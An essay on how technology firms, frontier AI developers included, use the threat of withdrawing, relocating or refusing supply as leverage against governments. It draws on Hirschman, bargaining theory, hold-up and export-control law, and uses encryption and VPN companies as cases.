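# Exit options of technology firms as leverage between developers and states

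## What it means for a technology firm to leave

An exit option is the ability to end a relationship whose terms have become unacceptable. A technology firm can exit its relationship with a government by withdrawing a product from the country, moving its headquarters abroad, or declining to sell to the state. If the government needs what it would lose, the prospect of departure gives the firm some influence over laws and contracts. Governments can push back by making departure expensive or illegal. Crypto exchanges, defence suppliers and makers of encrypted messaging apps have all used exit, or the threat of it, in disputes with states. Exit options now also matter for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level, because they negotiate with governments over safety tests, release conditions and how states may use their models.

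### Exit and voice

The vocabulary for such disputes comes from the economist Albert Hirschman. His 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* describes two ways people respond when they grow unhappy with an organisation they belong to or buy from. Some leave, which he called exit, and others stay and complain in the hope of changing things, which he called voice. *Exit, Voice, and the State* (Hirschman 1978) applied both terms to governments. A firm exercises voice towards a state through lobbying, lawsuits and public argument. It exits by ending some relation with that state.

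The option of exit can strengthen voice because it makes a complaint harder to ignore. A minister can disregard a company's objection to a bill, but if the company would shut its service on the day the bill takes effect, the minister has to weigh the bill against the loss of the service. When leaving is very easy, however, people hardly bother to argue. Hirschman drew on anthropologists' accounts of small bands in Central Brazil and Central Africa, whose discontented members moved away, and concluded that political argument contributes little in such societies. A firm that cannot leave may complain loudly, but it has only money, lawyers and persuasion to back its complaints. The threat of exit is probably most useful to a firm that could leave but would much rather stay.

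*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, a later formal reworking of Hirschman's scheme, describes power as coming into play when people can reach their goals only by influencing others or by escaping their influence. A firm that threatens to leave uses the prospect of escape to gain influence.

People have long disagreed about whether the power to leave is a good thing. In the eighteenth century, Montesquieu welcomed the bill of exchange, a written order to pay that let merchants hold wealth in a form no ruler could easily find or seize. He thought it forced princes to govern more wisely than they had intended. Hirschman was less positive about modern capital flight. He observed that owners of capital often flee or threaten to flee when a government plans to tax the privileges of the rich or share out the gains of growth, and that this makes reform more costly even when it goes ahead.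 The threat of exit can therefore protect people from an arbitrary government or protect a firm from a law that most voters want.

### Three kinds of exit

Market withdrawal means that a firm stops offering a product, or a single feature, to users in one country. In 2010 Google stopped running its censored search engine in mainland China and redirected visitors to its Hong Kong site. A firm that withdraws loses its users and revenue in the country, often to a rival. The state loses the service, some jobs, some tax revenue and some of its power over the firm, which now has less in the country to fine or seize. Users bear most of the harm, so a threat to leave puts pressure on a government mainly through public anger, and a firm whose product few people would miss has little leverage. Signal, the encrypted messaging service, has relied on threats to leave.

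Relocation means moving a firm's legal home, management, staff or equipment to another jurisdiction. Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. A company can also change its place of incorporation through paperwork without moving its staff. It then gives up little, and the state loses little more than some tax and legal authority. If the people and equipment move too, the firm gives up its local suppliers, its recruiting network and any favour it had with officials. The state loses jobs and a tax base and, in a strategic industry, the ability to make the product.

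Another option is refusal to supply, in which a firm stays where it is but declines to sell to the government, either at all or on the terms the government demands. Google did this in 2018, when it chose not to renew its work on Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The firm loses the contract and perhaps the goodwill of a very large customer. The state loses a capability until it finds or builds a substitute, which may take a week or several years. Ordinary users notice no change. Refusal is easy to carry out, but it may harm the firm later, because a firm that stays in the country remains within reach of every regulator, tax office and court that the government can turn on it.

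### Home states and host states

How much a firm loses by leaving a state depends heavily on whether that state is its home or a host. The home state is where the firm has its headquarters and most of the assets it cannot easily move. A host state is one where it sells or operates without being based there.

If a company earns four per cent of its revenue in a host country, withdrawing costs it at most that revenue, less what it spent to serve the country. It keeps its offices, staff, technology and other customers, and it can usually return later. Leaving the home state puts all of these at risk at once, and few firms that have gone to the trouble of moving will soon move back. Threats to leave a host state are therefore common, while threats to leave a home state deserve more suspicion. The distinction is weaker when a host state accounts for a third of a firm's sales or houses its main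 data centre.

Adam Smith identified the source of the difference when he compared land with capital, which he called stock. In a passage that Hirschman quotes, Smith wrote that a landowner necessarily belongs to the country where the land lies, while "the proprietor of stock is properly a citizen of the world" and will move it elsewhere if the tax collector becomes too vexatious. Most technology firms own both kinds of property. Their software can be moved like Smith's stock, but their buildings and power connections are fixed in place like land, and most of these are in the home state.

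The size of the home country also matters. Hirschman argued in 1978 that capital flight is a weaker weapon in the largest and most powerful countries, because owners there feel they have nowhere else to go. He expected them to turn to voice instead and to work hard to influence public opinion and public policy. He was writing about capitalists in general, but the point applies to any firm whose home country is its biggest market.

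### Why governments defer to business, and when they do not

In his 1977 book *Politics and Markets*, the political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the best-known account of why governments mind losing firms. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* sets out his argument. In a market economy, private managers decide where to build, whom to employ and how much to invest. A government can forbid a firm many things, but it cannot order it to invest and can only offer inducements such as tax breaks, subsidies, roads and favourable laws. Since unemployment and stagnation can bring a government down, officials attend to what business needs without being asked. Lindblom wrote that an official who grants business its privileged position "does not have to be bribed, duped, or pressured to do so".

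Blokland's example is the car factory that Tesla opened in 2022 in Brandenburg, a German state with about 2.5 million people and an annual output of about €74 billion. The factory required an estimated €5 billion of investment and was expected to create 12,000 jobs initially. Other German states wanted it, and Brandenburg's premier and economy minister courted Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, in person. Yet at the start of 2022 Tesla still had no final building permit. It had built the plant on provisional permits while residents and environmental groups pursued their objections. Tesla could choose among sites before construction, but once it had invested billions of euros in this one, it faced the danger economists call hold-up.

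Lindblom's claim, stated generally, doesn't explain why governments often pass laws that most firms oppose, or why market economies differ widely in how they treat business. Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, answer that the power he described is real but varies. They call it structural power, meaning influence that comes from investment decisions, and distinguish it from instrumental power, which comes from lobbying, donations and friends in office. Structural power depends on how far policymakers believe that investment will leave, and therefore on how easily firms can move their assets. Even a mobile firm sends only a crude signal, since the fear of losing investment can lead a government to drop an idea but doesn't show which policy it should adopt instead.

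Hacker and Pierson draw their evidence from the early American welfare state. Before the Great Depression, individual US states made most social policy, and their leaders feared that employers would move to a neighboring state. That fear held back reform even where employers did no lobbying. The Depression shifted decisions to the federal government, and leaving the country is much harder for an employer than leaving a single state. Employers had to fall back on lobbying, and Congress passed the Social Security Act in 1935. Mobility cannot explain all of this, because the Depression also turned the political climate against business, as Hacker and Pierson acknowledge. But the sequence fits their argument better than the view that business always wins or always loses.

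Two refinements apply to technology firms. *Structural Power in Latin America*, a Duck of Minerva blog essay on investors and governments, stresses that capital able to move may still have little influence if officials do not expect it to move. Farrell and Newman argue in *Structuring Power* that exit options result from struggles among actors with different interests and political opportunities, not simply from globalisation. A government can therefore widen or narrow them.

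Lindblom's mechanism also differs from the cases that make headlines. It works without threats, through thousands of separate decisions that add up to a recession or a boom. A single company that announces its departure is acting deliberately, and its loss will seldom show up in national unemployment figures. The government needs some other reason to care, such as a product with millions of users or a capability that no competitor offers.

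### What a frontier developer would have to move

If mobility determines how much a threat to leave is worth, a frontier developer's leverage depends on how easily it can move its inputs across a border. The six main inputs differ enormously in this respect. The table ranks them from easiest to hardest to move, leaving the law aside for now.

| Input | What it is | What moving it abroad takes |
|---|---|---|
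| Model weights | The numbers that make up a trained model | Copying a file |
| Capital | Money from investors, lenders and sales | A bank transfer for cash; investors' consent for the rest |
| Customers | People, firms and agencies that pay for access | No physical move, but some buyers will not follow |
| Staff | The researchers and engineers who build the models | Visas, housing and each person's agreement |
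| Chips | Specialised processors that train and run models | Removal, shipping and installation, with the owner's permission |
| Data centres | Buildings that supply the chips with power, cooling and network links | Building or renting a replacement |

*What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a guide by the law firm Jenner & Block, describes model weights as the numerical parameters that encode a model's intelligence. A model with one trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection in under half an hour. A data centre needs land, construction crews and a grid connection, which a firm cannot take with it.

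The middle of the ranking is open to argument. Customers could rank higher or lower depending on who they are, since consumers may not care where a chatbot's maker has its headquarters, while a defence ministry cares a great deal. Chips often belong to a cloud company that rents them to the developer. The developer cannot move rented chips, but it does not need to if it can rent enough elsewhere.

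The inputs that are easy to move do not replace those that are hard to move. Weights are useless without chips to run them on. A developer that left with its weights and cash, but without most of its researchers and computing capacity, would have one good product and a poor chance of training the next. In a fast-moving field, such a firm would gradually go out of business.

### Export controls and the deemed export rule

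Laws such as export controls change the ranking. An export control requires a government licence to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad or to share them with foreign nationals. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Department of Commerce, runs these controls for most commercial technology under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines an export more broadly than everyday usage does. The definition covers any shipment or transmission out of the United States, as well as the release of "technology" or source code, the human-readable form of a program, to a foreign person inside the country. Lawyers call such a release a deemed export, because the law treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Deemed exports do not include releases of object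 code, the compiled form that a machine runs.

If a Brazilian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco reads controlled source code on a colleague's screen, the employer has made an export to Brazil, even though the code never left the building. BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) list reading, conversation and written exchange as ways technology can be released. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for researchers, adds demonstrations and site visits. The employer needs a licence only if sending the same code to Brazil would require one, and the rule does not apply to lawful permanent residents or to certain protected people. Each application covers one person and includes a résumé and a plan for keeping unlicensed staff away from the technology. BIS's policy is to approve applications if it sees no unacceptable risk of diversion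 and the employer accepts its conditions, so for most engineers the rule means delay and paperwork. The rule matters for exit because it covers knowledge, so a developer cannot avoid a control on its methods by leaving the files behind and explaining the methods to a new team abroad.

US export controls on model weights have shifted more than once. In January 2025 the Department of Commerce issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models, according to the congressional auditor GAO. The department later told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, but the law firm Pillsbury warns exporters that it remains codified and legally in effect.

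Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, reports that in June 2026, for the first time, the department asserted jurisdiction over an AI model as an item in its own right and BIS counted giving someone access to the model as an export. On that reading, a developer can export a model by letting a customer abroad log in to it, even if the model never leaves a server in Virginia.

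## How an exit option changes a bargain

When a technology firm and a government would both gain from a deal, they have to settle how to divide the gain. Each party's outside option is what it would get from its best alternative to the deal. For the firm, this might be the profit it could earn in another country, and for the government, a rival's weaker product. A good outside option can improve a party's terms even if the party never uses it. How much it helps depends on how the parties bargain, and two standard models differ on whether a government gains anything by closing off a firm's exit.

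### The Nash split

*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein 1989), a survey of the theory, reports that for years economists tended to think the outcome of a two-sided bargain depended on a vague quality called bargaining ability. The mathematician John Nash made the question precise in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), which assumes two bargainers who are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences. His *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950) describes two ways to find the outcome. The first is to list general properties that any solution should have and show that only one outcome has them all. The second is to model the steps of the negotiation.

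Nash's solution is the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over what each would have without a deal. If both sides care only about money and neither minds risk, each gets the value of its outside option plus half of the remaining surplus.

If the deal is worth 100 in total, the firm's outside option is worth 40 and the state's is worth 10, an agreement creates 50 more than the two options combined. Each side gets its outside option plus half of that 50, which leaves the firm with 65 and the state with 35. The product of the gains is 25 times 25, or 625. If the firm got 70 instead, the gains would be 30 and 20, and the product would fall to 600.

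If the government passes a law that makes leaving worthless to the firm, the firm's option falls from 40 to 0 and the surplus to be shared rises to 90. Each side takes 45 of it, and the firm ends up with 45 and the state with 55. The law is an exit barrier, and it moves 20 from the firm to the state even though the firm did not intend to leave.

For any pair of options that add up to less than 100, the rule is:

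firm's share = 50 + (firm's option − state's option) ÷ 2

Only the difference between the two sides' options matters, and each extra point of difference moves the final terms by half a point. A government can therefore get better terms without restricting anyone. If it found a substitute supplier worth 50 to it and left the firm's option at 40, it would get 55, the same as if it blocked the exit. Attitudes to risk also matter, because Nash measured gains by how much the parties value them. A party that fears a breakdown will settle for less than this calculation gives.

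### The outside option principle

In *An Outside Option Experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) objected to this way of using Nash's solution. They wrote that economists had often been naive in treating outside options as the payoffs from disagreement. In their analysis, an outside option affects the deal only if its holder would do better by taking it. A firm that expects 50 from the talks would lose 10 by walking out to collect 40. The government can work this out too, so it has no reason to pay the firm to stay.

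The figure of 50 comes from a model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982. Two parties take turns to make offers, and each refusal delays a deal and reduces its value. Suppose each round of delay removes a tenth of the value, and whoever makes the offer gets a share *x*. The other party could refuse, make the next offer and get *x* a round later, which is worth 0.9*x* now. The first party offers that amount and keeps the rest, so *x* = 1 − 0.9*x*, and *x* is about 53 per cent. The responder gets about 47 per cent and accepts at once. When offers follow each other quickly, a single round of delay removes almost no value, so the advantage of going first disappears and each side gets close to 50.

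Now suppose either party can leave after refusing an offer. A firm whose outside option is worth 40 would still rather stay and get 50, so the option changes nothing. If the option is worth 60, the state has to offer 60 to keep the firm and has no reason to offer more, which leaves the state with 40. In this model, an outside option sets a minimum on what its holder receives, and that minimum affects the split only if it is above 50.

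The two models give these results when the state's option stays at 10:

| Firm's outside option | Nash split (firm / state) | Outside option principle (firm / state) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 / 55 | 50 / 50 |
| 40 | 65 / 35 | 50 / 50 |
| 60 | 75 / 25 | 60 / 40 |

Under the outside option principle, a government that spends money or goodwill to block an exit option worth 40 gains nothing. Blocking an option worth 60 brings the state 30 in the Nash split but only 10 under the principle.

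The equal split depends on the parties being equally patient. Binmore and colleagues show in their survey that when offers come quickly, each side's share is inversely proportional to its discount rate, so the more patient side gets more. If a government with an election ahead discounts delay at three times the firm's rate, the firm gets 75 percent even if it has no exit option. A start-up that will run out of cash in six months is the less patient side and gets the smaller share.

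### When each model fits

The survey distinguishes three ways talks can fail: one party may leave for its best alternative, an outside event may end the talks, or the deadlock may continue. The starting point for Nash's solution should be what the parties receive during a deadlock or after an unplanned breakdown. What they could get by leaving on purpose only sets a minimum for what they will accept. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) studied two models, one in which impatience pushes the parties to agree and one in which the risk of a breakdown does. They showed that, with the correct starting point, both models approach the Nash solution as that pressure becomes very small.

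The Nash split is the better guide when a party can benefit from its alternative while the talks go on. A software company that refuses to supply a defence ministry, for example, can keep its engineers on commercial contracts and earn money from them through a year of negotiations. The same is true of a firm that switches off a service during a dispute and can switch it back on later. As in a strike, each side's strength depends on what it earns or loses while the dispute lasts.

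Relocation usually fits the outside option principle better than the Nash split. A company can collect its 40 only by moving its headquarters and staff, which ends the bargain, and it will not move while it expects 50 from staying. The Nash split applies again if a court ruling, an election or a leaked memo could end the talks at any moment and leave both sides with their alternatives. An option of 40 then affects the result even though the firm would never walk out to take it. Disputes between large firms and governments often carry some risk of this kind, which is a reason to expect many results to fall between the two columns of the table.

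Small changes in procedure can also alter the outcome. In the model above, a party can leave only after it has heard and refused an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to keep it. The survey describes a variant by the economist Avner Shaked in which a party can leave as soon as the other side refuses its own offer. A firm could then tell the government to accept its proposal by Friday or lose the service. This variant has more than one equilibrium, and the government believes the threat in only some of them. An exit option can even hurt its holder. Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* models a seller who does not know how much the buyer values the good. Buyers who value it little can normally show this by replying slowly. If the seller can stop waiting and sell elsewhere, slow replies become less useful as a signal, eager buyers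 have less reason to accept at once, and the seller ends up worse off.

Experiments give the theory mixed support. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton found that the outside option principle predicted their subjects' deals better than the conventional use of Nash's solution. Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied the outside options, the cost of delay, the chance of a breakdown and who moved first. Their data largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, players with one seemed to expect this, and many outcomes were inefficient. But when the theory predicted a larger difference between two situations, behaviour also tended to differ more. The models probably predict the direction in which a change in exit options will move a bargain better than they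 predict the exact terms. Both experiments gave their subjects clear information about what was at stake, which governments seldom have.

### How likely a threat must be before a state should concede

A firm knows much more than officials do about whether it would leave, and it has a strong incentive to exaggerate its willingness to do so. Jensen (2017), in *Exit Options in Firm-Government Negotiations*, recounts how South Carolina raised its offer to BMW from $35 million to $150 million after Nebraska made a competing bid. Internal company documents later showed that Nebraska had never been a contender.

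A state that cannot tell whether a firm is bluffing should concede if the chance that the threat is real, multiplied by what the state would lose if the firm left, is greater than what it would lose by conceding. Suppose the state would lose 200 from the firm's departure and 30 from the concession. Thirty divided by 200 is 0.15, so the state should concede if it thinks the chance of departure is above 15 per cent, even if it believes the firm is probably bluffing.

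Daniel Ellsberg used the same kind of threshold to study nuclear deterrence. *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg 1960) defines the Soviet Union's "critical risk" as the probability of an American attack at which Soviet leaders would be indifferent between striking first and waiting. A low critical risk is dangerous because even weak evidence of an attack can then lead them to strike first. Similarly, a state with a low threshold may make a concession even when it thinks a company is unlikely to leave. A ministry that runs its payroll, email and records on one company's software might lose 1,000 if the company left, so its threshold for a concession that would lose it 30 falls to 3 per cent.

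The best evidence on how often such threats are real concerns tax breaks that American states and cities offer to attract or keep investment. Jensen studied Chapter 313, a Texas programme that limited the property taxes of large industrial projects. A company that invested $1 billion might pay tax on only the first $100 million. Using data on the agreements, a survey of officials and other insiders, and case studies of more than 80 projects, he concluded that only 15 per cent of participating firms would have gone to another state without the tax break. Bartik (2018), in *'But For' Percentages for Economic Development Incentives*, reviewed 34 estimates from 30 studies. He concluded that a typical incentive changes the decisions of between 2 and 25 per cent of firms, and warned that many of the studies overestimate this share.

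With the earlier numbers, Jensen's 15 per cent falls exactly on the threshold. If 100 firms each threaten to leave, paying all of them costs the state 3,000. Fifteen of the threats are real, so the payments prevent losses of 15 times 200, which is also 3,000. At Bartik's lower figure of 2 per cent, the state would spend the same 3,000 to prevent losses of only 400. At his upper figure, it would prevent losses of 5,000, and paying everyone would be worthwhile.

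These figures concern firms choosing where to invest, so they should not be applied directly to a messaging service that threatens to withdraw or an AI company that threatens to move. A company that publicly threatens to abandon its users puts its reputation at risk, whereas a firm asking for a tax break risks very little. Base rates from tax incentives still give officials a reason not to assume that every threat is sincere.

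The calculation also leaves out what happens afterwards. If one concession encourages the firm to make two more demands of the same size, the total cost of giving way is 90, and the threshold rises to 45 per cent. Conceding is also worth less if the firm might leave anyway. The officials who decide may not bear the cost themselves. Texas school districts approved essentially every application for a tax break, although in many cases it was an open secret that the company had already chosen its site. The districts could negotiate supplemental payments from the companies, so a district could gain from a tax break that brought the state nothing.

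A firm that threatens to leave but stays after winning a concession may have been bluffing, or it may have stayed because of the concession. In 2013 the aircraft maker Boeing said it might build its new 777X outside Washington State, and 45 locations in 22 states made bids. Boeing stayed in Washington with a union contract more favourable to the company and an incentive deal that could be worth up to $9 billion. It is hard for outsiders to know whether Boeing would have left without these concessions.

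### What makes a threat to leave credible

A credible threat is one the firm would be willing and able to carry out if the government refused. If the firm's outside option is worth 60 and the government offers 50, the firm would gain by leaving. Anyone who knows these values will expect it to leave, so it needs no dramatic announcement. A threat is harder to make credible if the outside option is worth only 40, because the firm would lose 10 by leaving and has to persuade the government that it would leave anyway.

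The economist Thomas Schelling studied how bargainers make their limits believable in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). In one example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Simply saying he will go no higher is unconvincing. But if he signs a binding bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 should he pay more than $16,000, and shows the seller the contract, his claim becomes true. He strengthens his position by giving up his freedom to choose. Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968) lists four ways to make a threat plausible when carrying it out would hurt the person making it: bind oneself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, make the victim unsure what a rational person would do, or appear irrational. Large companies answer to shareholders and boards, so they rely mainly on the first two.

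A company's threat to leave a country is more credible if it earns little revenue there. This is probably the easiest sign of credibility for a government to check, because the figure is often in the company's published accounts. A company that earns 30 per cent of its income in a country will have trouble explaining to its investors why it should leave over a principle.

A prepared destination helps a firm bargain because it lowers the cost of leaving and is hard to fake. A firm that has rented offices abroad, obtained visas for its staff and moved some of its computing there has already covered part of the cost of moving. That spending also improves its outside option, so it can raise the firm's share in the Nash split even if the government never doubted the threat. But the preparation can look like disloyalty, and a government that would have compromised may decide to find another supplier.

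Reputation can make it rational for a firm to accept a loss in one negotiation. Schelling observed that a party with many other negotiations under way can point to the damage that a concession in this one would do in the others. Suppose the firm whose exit option is worth 40 would get 50 by accepting a government's demand, but five other governments would then make the same demand and each would reduce the firm's gain by 3. Accepting is now worth 35, so the firm does better by leaving. This works only if the other governments can see what the firm did. A firm that wants to commit itself therefore has a reason to make its promise publicly and in plain words, and a government has a reason to prefer private talks.

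A company's past exits are evidence that it is willing and able to leave. If it has already left one country over the same issue, it has shown how much it values the principle, and it will look foolish if it accepts the same terms from the next government. But officials should check how similar the cases are. An exit from a small host state, where the company had little to lose, is weak evidence of whether it would leave its home state.

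Governments can use the same tactics. Schelling advised a party that expects a threat to act before the threat is made. Once parliament has passed a law and gone into recess, ministers can truthfully tell a firm that they have no power to change it. A government can also give the firm an excuse to stay without appearing to break its vow to leave, such as an official statement that the law will not apply to its product for now. Commitment is dangerous when both sides use it at once. If a company vows to leave unless a clause is removed and a minister vows to keep the clause, the company may leave even though both would have preferred a compromise.

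### Hold-up and the obsolescing bargain

A firm's outside option often gets worse once it has invested, as Tesla's did in Brandenburg. Economists call an investment a relationship-specific asset if it is worth much more inside one relationship than anywhere else. Hold-up means demanding better terms after the other side has made such an investment.

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, explain hold-up with a printing press. The owner installs it for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day, which just covers the press's daily fixed cost of $4,000 and running costs of $1,500. A second publisher would pay at most $3,500. After the installation, the first publisher can claim that business is bad and cut his payment almost to $3,500. The owner will accept because he has no better customer, and he will lose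 nearly $2,000 a day. Without the second publisher, the owner's best alternative would be to move the press elsewhere, which would bring him only $1,000 a day after running costs, so the first publisher could cut the payment almost to $2,500.

The danger causes waste even if nobody acts on it. Owners choose less specialised equipment, and publishers pay for standby presses they would otherwise not need. Klein and colleagues discuss two main remedies. The parties can merge, or sign a long contract that a court or the fear of losing future business will enforce. Both remedies are weaker when the other party is a state. A firm cannot merge with a government without becoming a public body, and a government can rewrite the law under which a court would judge the contract. A footnote to their article applies the point to private investment in countries they describe as politically unstable and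 "opportunistic". In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, the economist Oliver Williamson called the shift from many possible partners to one "the fundamental transformation" (Williamson 1985).

Raymond Vernon had already described the same shift between multinational companies and host countries in his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) set out his theory in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*. At first the company has more bargaining power because it can invest in several countries, so a government offers it generous terms. Once the mine or refinery is built, the company can't move it. The government may also notice that profits are higher than anyone expected and that much of the money goes abroad. Local engineers learn the business, and local firms may become able to replace the foreign one. The government then asks for higher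 taxes or a share of the ownership, and in the extreme case it seizes the asset. Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain" because the original terms lose their force once the company has committed its investment.

A firm that sees this coming may refuse to invest. Suppose the deal worth 100 requires a data centre that the firm must build first, at a cost of 48. The firm's option of 40 is now what the finished data centre would earn from other customers, and a ban on serving them would reduce it to 0. If the firm expects to keep its other customers, the Nash split would give it 65, or 17 after the cost of the data centre, so it builds. If it expects the ban, the split would give it 45, a loss of 3 after that cost, so it does not build.

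The state also loses from this. Without the data centre there is no deal, and the state gets only its outside option of 10 instead of 35. It would gain by promising in advance to leave the exit open, but the firm has reason to doubt that promise, because breaking it once the data centre is built would raise the state's share from 35 to 55. A government may therefore want to commit itself, for example through an investment treaty that limits its freedom to change agreed terms.

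Under the outside option principle, the problem disappears for this project. The firm expects 50 whether or not the government bans other customers, so it builds and clears 2. But the principle doesn't always encourage investment more than the Nash split does. If the firm had to spend 55 to build, it would still clear 10 if it expected the Nash split and an open exit, but it would not build if it expected 50.

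The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart turned this reasoning into a theory of ownership in 1986. No contract can cover every event, so an asset's owner decides what happens to it in the cases the contract leaves out. Ownership improves the owner's alternatives if the relationship ends, which makes the owner more willing to invest. De Meza and Lockwood (1998), in *Does asset ownership always motivate managers?*, showed that the theory's results depend on the same distinction that separates the two bargaining models. The results hold if people can pursue their alternatives while they negotiate. If taking the alternative ends the talks, the results are very different, and sometimes a person with an important investment to make should not own the assets involved.

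### Mutual hold-up and hostages

Hold-up is mutual when each side has sunk investments that the other can exploit. The owner of the printing press can threaten the publisher too, because a newspaper that misses even a few days loses readers and advertising. Klein and colleagues note that the owner's threat to remove the press is credible, even if removal would break the contract and a court might forbid it, because the damage would come well before any judgment.

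Under the Nash split, the state's dependence on a firm can raise the firm's share as much as being free to leave would. Suppose the government has banned the firm from serving other customers, so the firm's option is 0, but state agencies have rebuilt their work around its product. Losing the product would now leave the state worse off than if it had never signed, so the state's option is −30. The firm gets half the total plus half of the 30-point gap between the options. That gives it 65 and the state 35, the same as when the firm was free to leave. A firm that expects the state to become this dependent will build the data centre for 48 despite the ban.

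The firm gains this leverage only if it can actually stop supplying the product. If the state could seize the data centre and run it with its own staff, an interruption would do it little harm. Losses that the state suffers every day during a deadlock also push it towards agreement more than losses that would begin only after a final rupture, if neither side expects a rupture.

If both sides depend on each other equally, the terms can be much the same as if neither depended on the other. When each side's exit option is worth −30, they still split the 100 equally. But a breakdown would now leave them worse off by a total of 160, because each would fall from 50 to −30. Both have strong reasons to keep the relationship going and more ways to hurt each other, which affects negotiations over terms ranging from price to safety in an AI contract.

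Deliberate dependence can therefore be useful. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) describes how trading partners protect an exchange by giving each other "hostages", things of value that a party forfeits if it cheats. It distinguishes credible commitments, which partners make to support an exchange, from credible threats, which one side makes to gain an advantage. Both usually involve irreversible, specialised investments. A state might pay for half of the data centre, so that it too loses money if the deal collapses. A firm might train government engineers to run its systems, which makes its promise of continued supply easier to believe and weakens any later threat to stop.

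A hostage protects an agreement only if the holder would use it after a breach. If punishing a company would also cut off a service that hospitals need, the company may reasonably expect the government to do nothing. The hostage should also be worth more to the party that gave it than to the party that holds it, because otherwise the holder may be tempted to keep it and end the deal. In this respect, a trained research team that would resign after a seizure is a safer hostage than a warehouse of valuable chips.

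### Whether the bargain obsolesces for mobile and knowledge-based firms

The wave of nationalisations in the early 1970s seemed to confirm Vernon's theory, although companies did not all suffer equally. Eden and colleagues summarise Theodore Moran's study of Chile, which nationalised the copper operations of two American companies in 1971. Kennecott had built alliances inside and outside the country and got nearly full compensation, while Anaconda had no domestic alliances and got no compensation. In Canada, oil companies defeated the government's National Energy Program. Although they could not move the oil fields, they enlisted the US government, moved drilling rigs out of the country and cancelled new investments.

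Manufacturers should be less vulnerable than mines because their plants are smaller and their knowledge is harder to copy. Stephen Kobrin tested this in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (Kobrin 1987), using data on 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. He found that bargaining power helped explain the terms between companies and governments, but that manufacturers' power did not have the built-in decline seen in mining and oil. Eden and colleagues report that his evidence against a decline was clearest in high-technology sectors.

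Two country studies found that some firms could keep or strengthen their bargaining position after investing. Sushil Vachani examined the Indian government's pressure on foreign-owned subsidiaries between 1973 and 1985 and found that firms with more advanced technology and larger investments were better able to protect their position over time. The finding about size is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of Vernon's theory, in which a larger sunk investment should make a firm easier to exploit. In Mexico, Douglas Bennett and Kenneth Sharpe found that the government was strongest when foreign carmakers first asked to enter, because they wanted access to its market. The companies grew stronger after they built ties with local suppliers and dealers, and the government continued to want the new technology they promised.

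Eden and colleagues conclude from such cases that original bargains seldom obsolesced in practice. They propose treating relations between firms and states as a series of bargains over many policies, with Vernon's pattern as a special case. This fits the evidence better than a general law of decline, but it predicts less, because power may shift either way from one round to the next. In *Integrating host-country political heterogeneity into MNE–state bargaining*, Bhaumik, Estrin and Narula (2023) add that researchers studying these bargains have examined differences among firms far more than political differences among host countries.

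The studies of manufacturing are also old and concern factories in developing countries. Kobrin measured bargaining success by the share of a subsidiary that the foreign parent owned, but a company can keep full ownership and still lose ground through taxes, price controls or rules about data. The manufacturers were protected mainly because the government wanted what they would bring next, so a firm that keeps supplying new models is in a stronger position than one whose finished product the state can go on using without the firm.

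## Withdrawing a product: encryption companies

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message on the sender's device so that only the recipient's device can unscramble it. The company that carries the message has no key, so it cannot read the contents or hand them to a government, even one with a warrant. Police and intelligence agencies have long wanted a way around this, and several countries have passed laws that let officials order companies to provide one. Some companies have threatened to leave those countries, and a few have left.

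### Why weakening a product in one country damages it everywhere

Makers of encrypted messaging apps find it harder than carmakers do to sell a weaker product in one country without putting off buyers in others. Conversations cross borders, so if Canada could read Canadians' messages, it could also read what their friends in Brazil wrote to them. Once a company has built a means of access for one government, other governments can demand to use it, and criminals can look for it. The law often forbids the company to disclose that it has been ordered to provide access, so customers everywhere cannot be sure their own version is still secure.

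As a rough calculation, suppose 2 per cent of a service's users live in the country that demands access. The service would lose those users by leaving, or keep them by complying but lose some users elsewhere. Leaving loses fewer users if more than about 2 per cent of those elsewhere would abandon the service over its compliance. If 40 per cent of its users lived in the country, the service would have to expect more than two-thirds of the rest to abandon it before leaving became the smaller loss.

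Similar reasoning applies to virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a customer's internet traffic through the provider's servers to hide where it comes from. Many VPN companies promise to keep no records of their customers' activity. In *Tech Exodus*, the Canadian law professor Michael Geist (2026) argues that a duty to retain such records is by itself incompatible with the product. In 2022 India ordered VPN providers to keep customer information for five years, and the minister responsible told companies they could leave if they disliked the rules. ExpressVPN, NordVPN, Surfshark and others removed their physical servers from India but kept offering Indian internet addresses from Singapore and the United Kingdom. The companies lost little by withdrawing, but they also put little pressure on the government, which kept the rule.

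Stored files are easier than conversations to treat differently from country to country, because they usually have only one owner. This allowed Apple to withdraw a single feature from Britain and keep it elsewhere.

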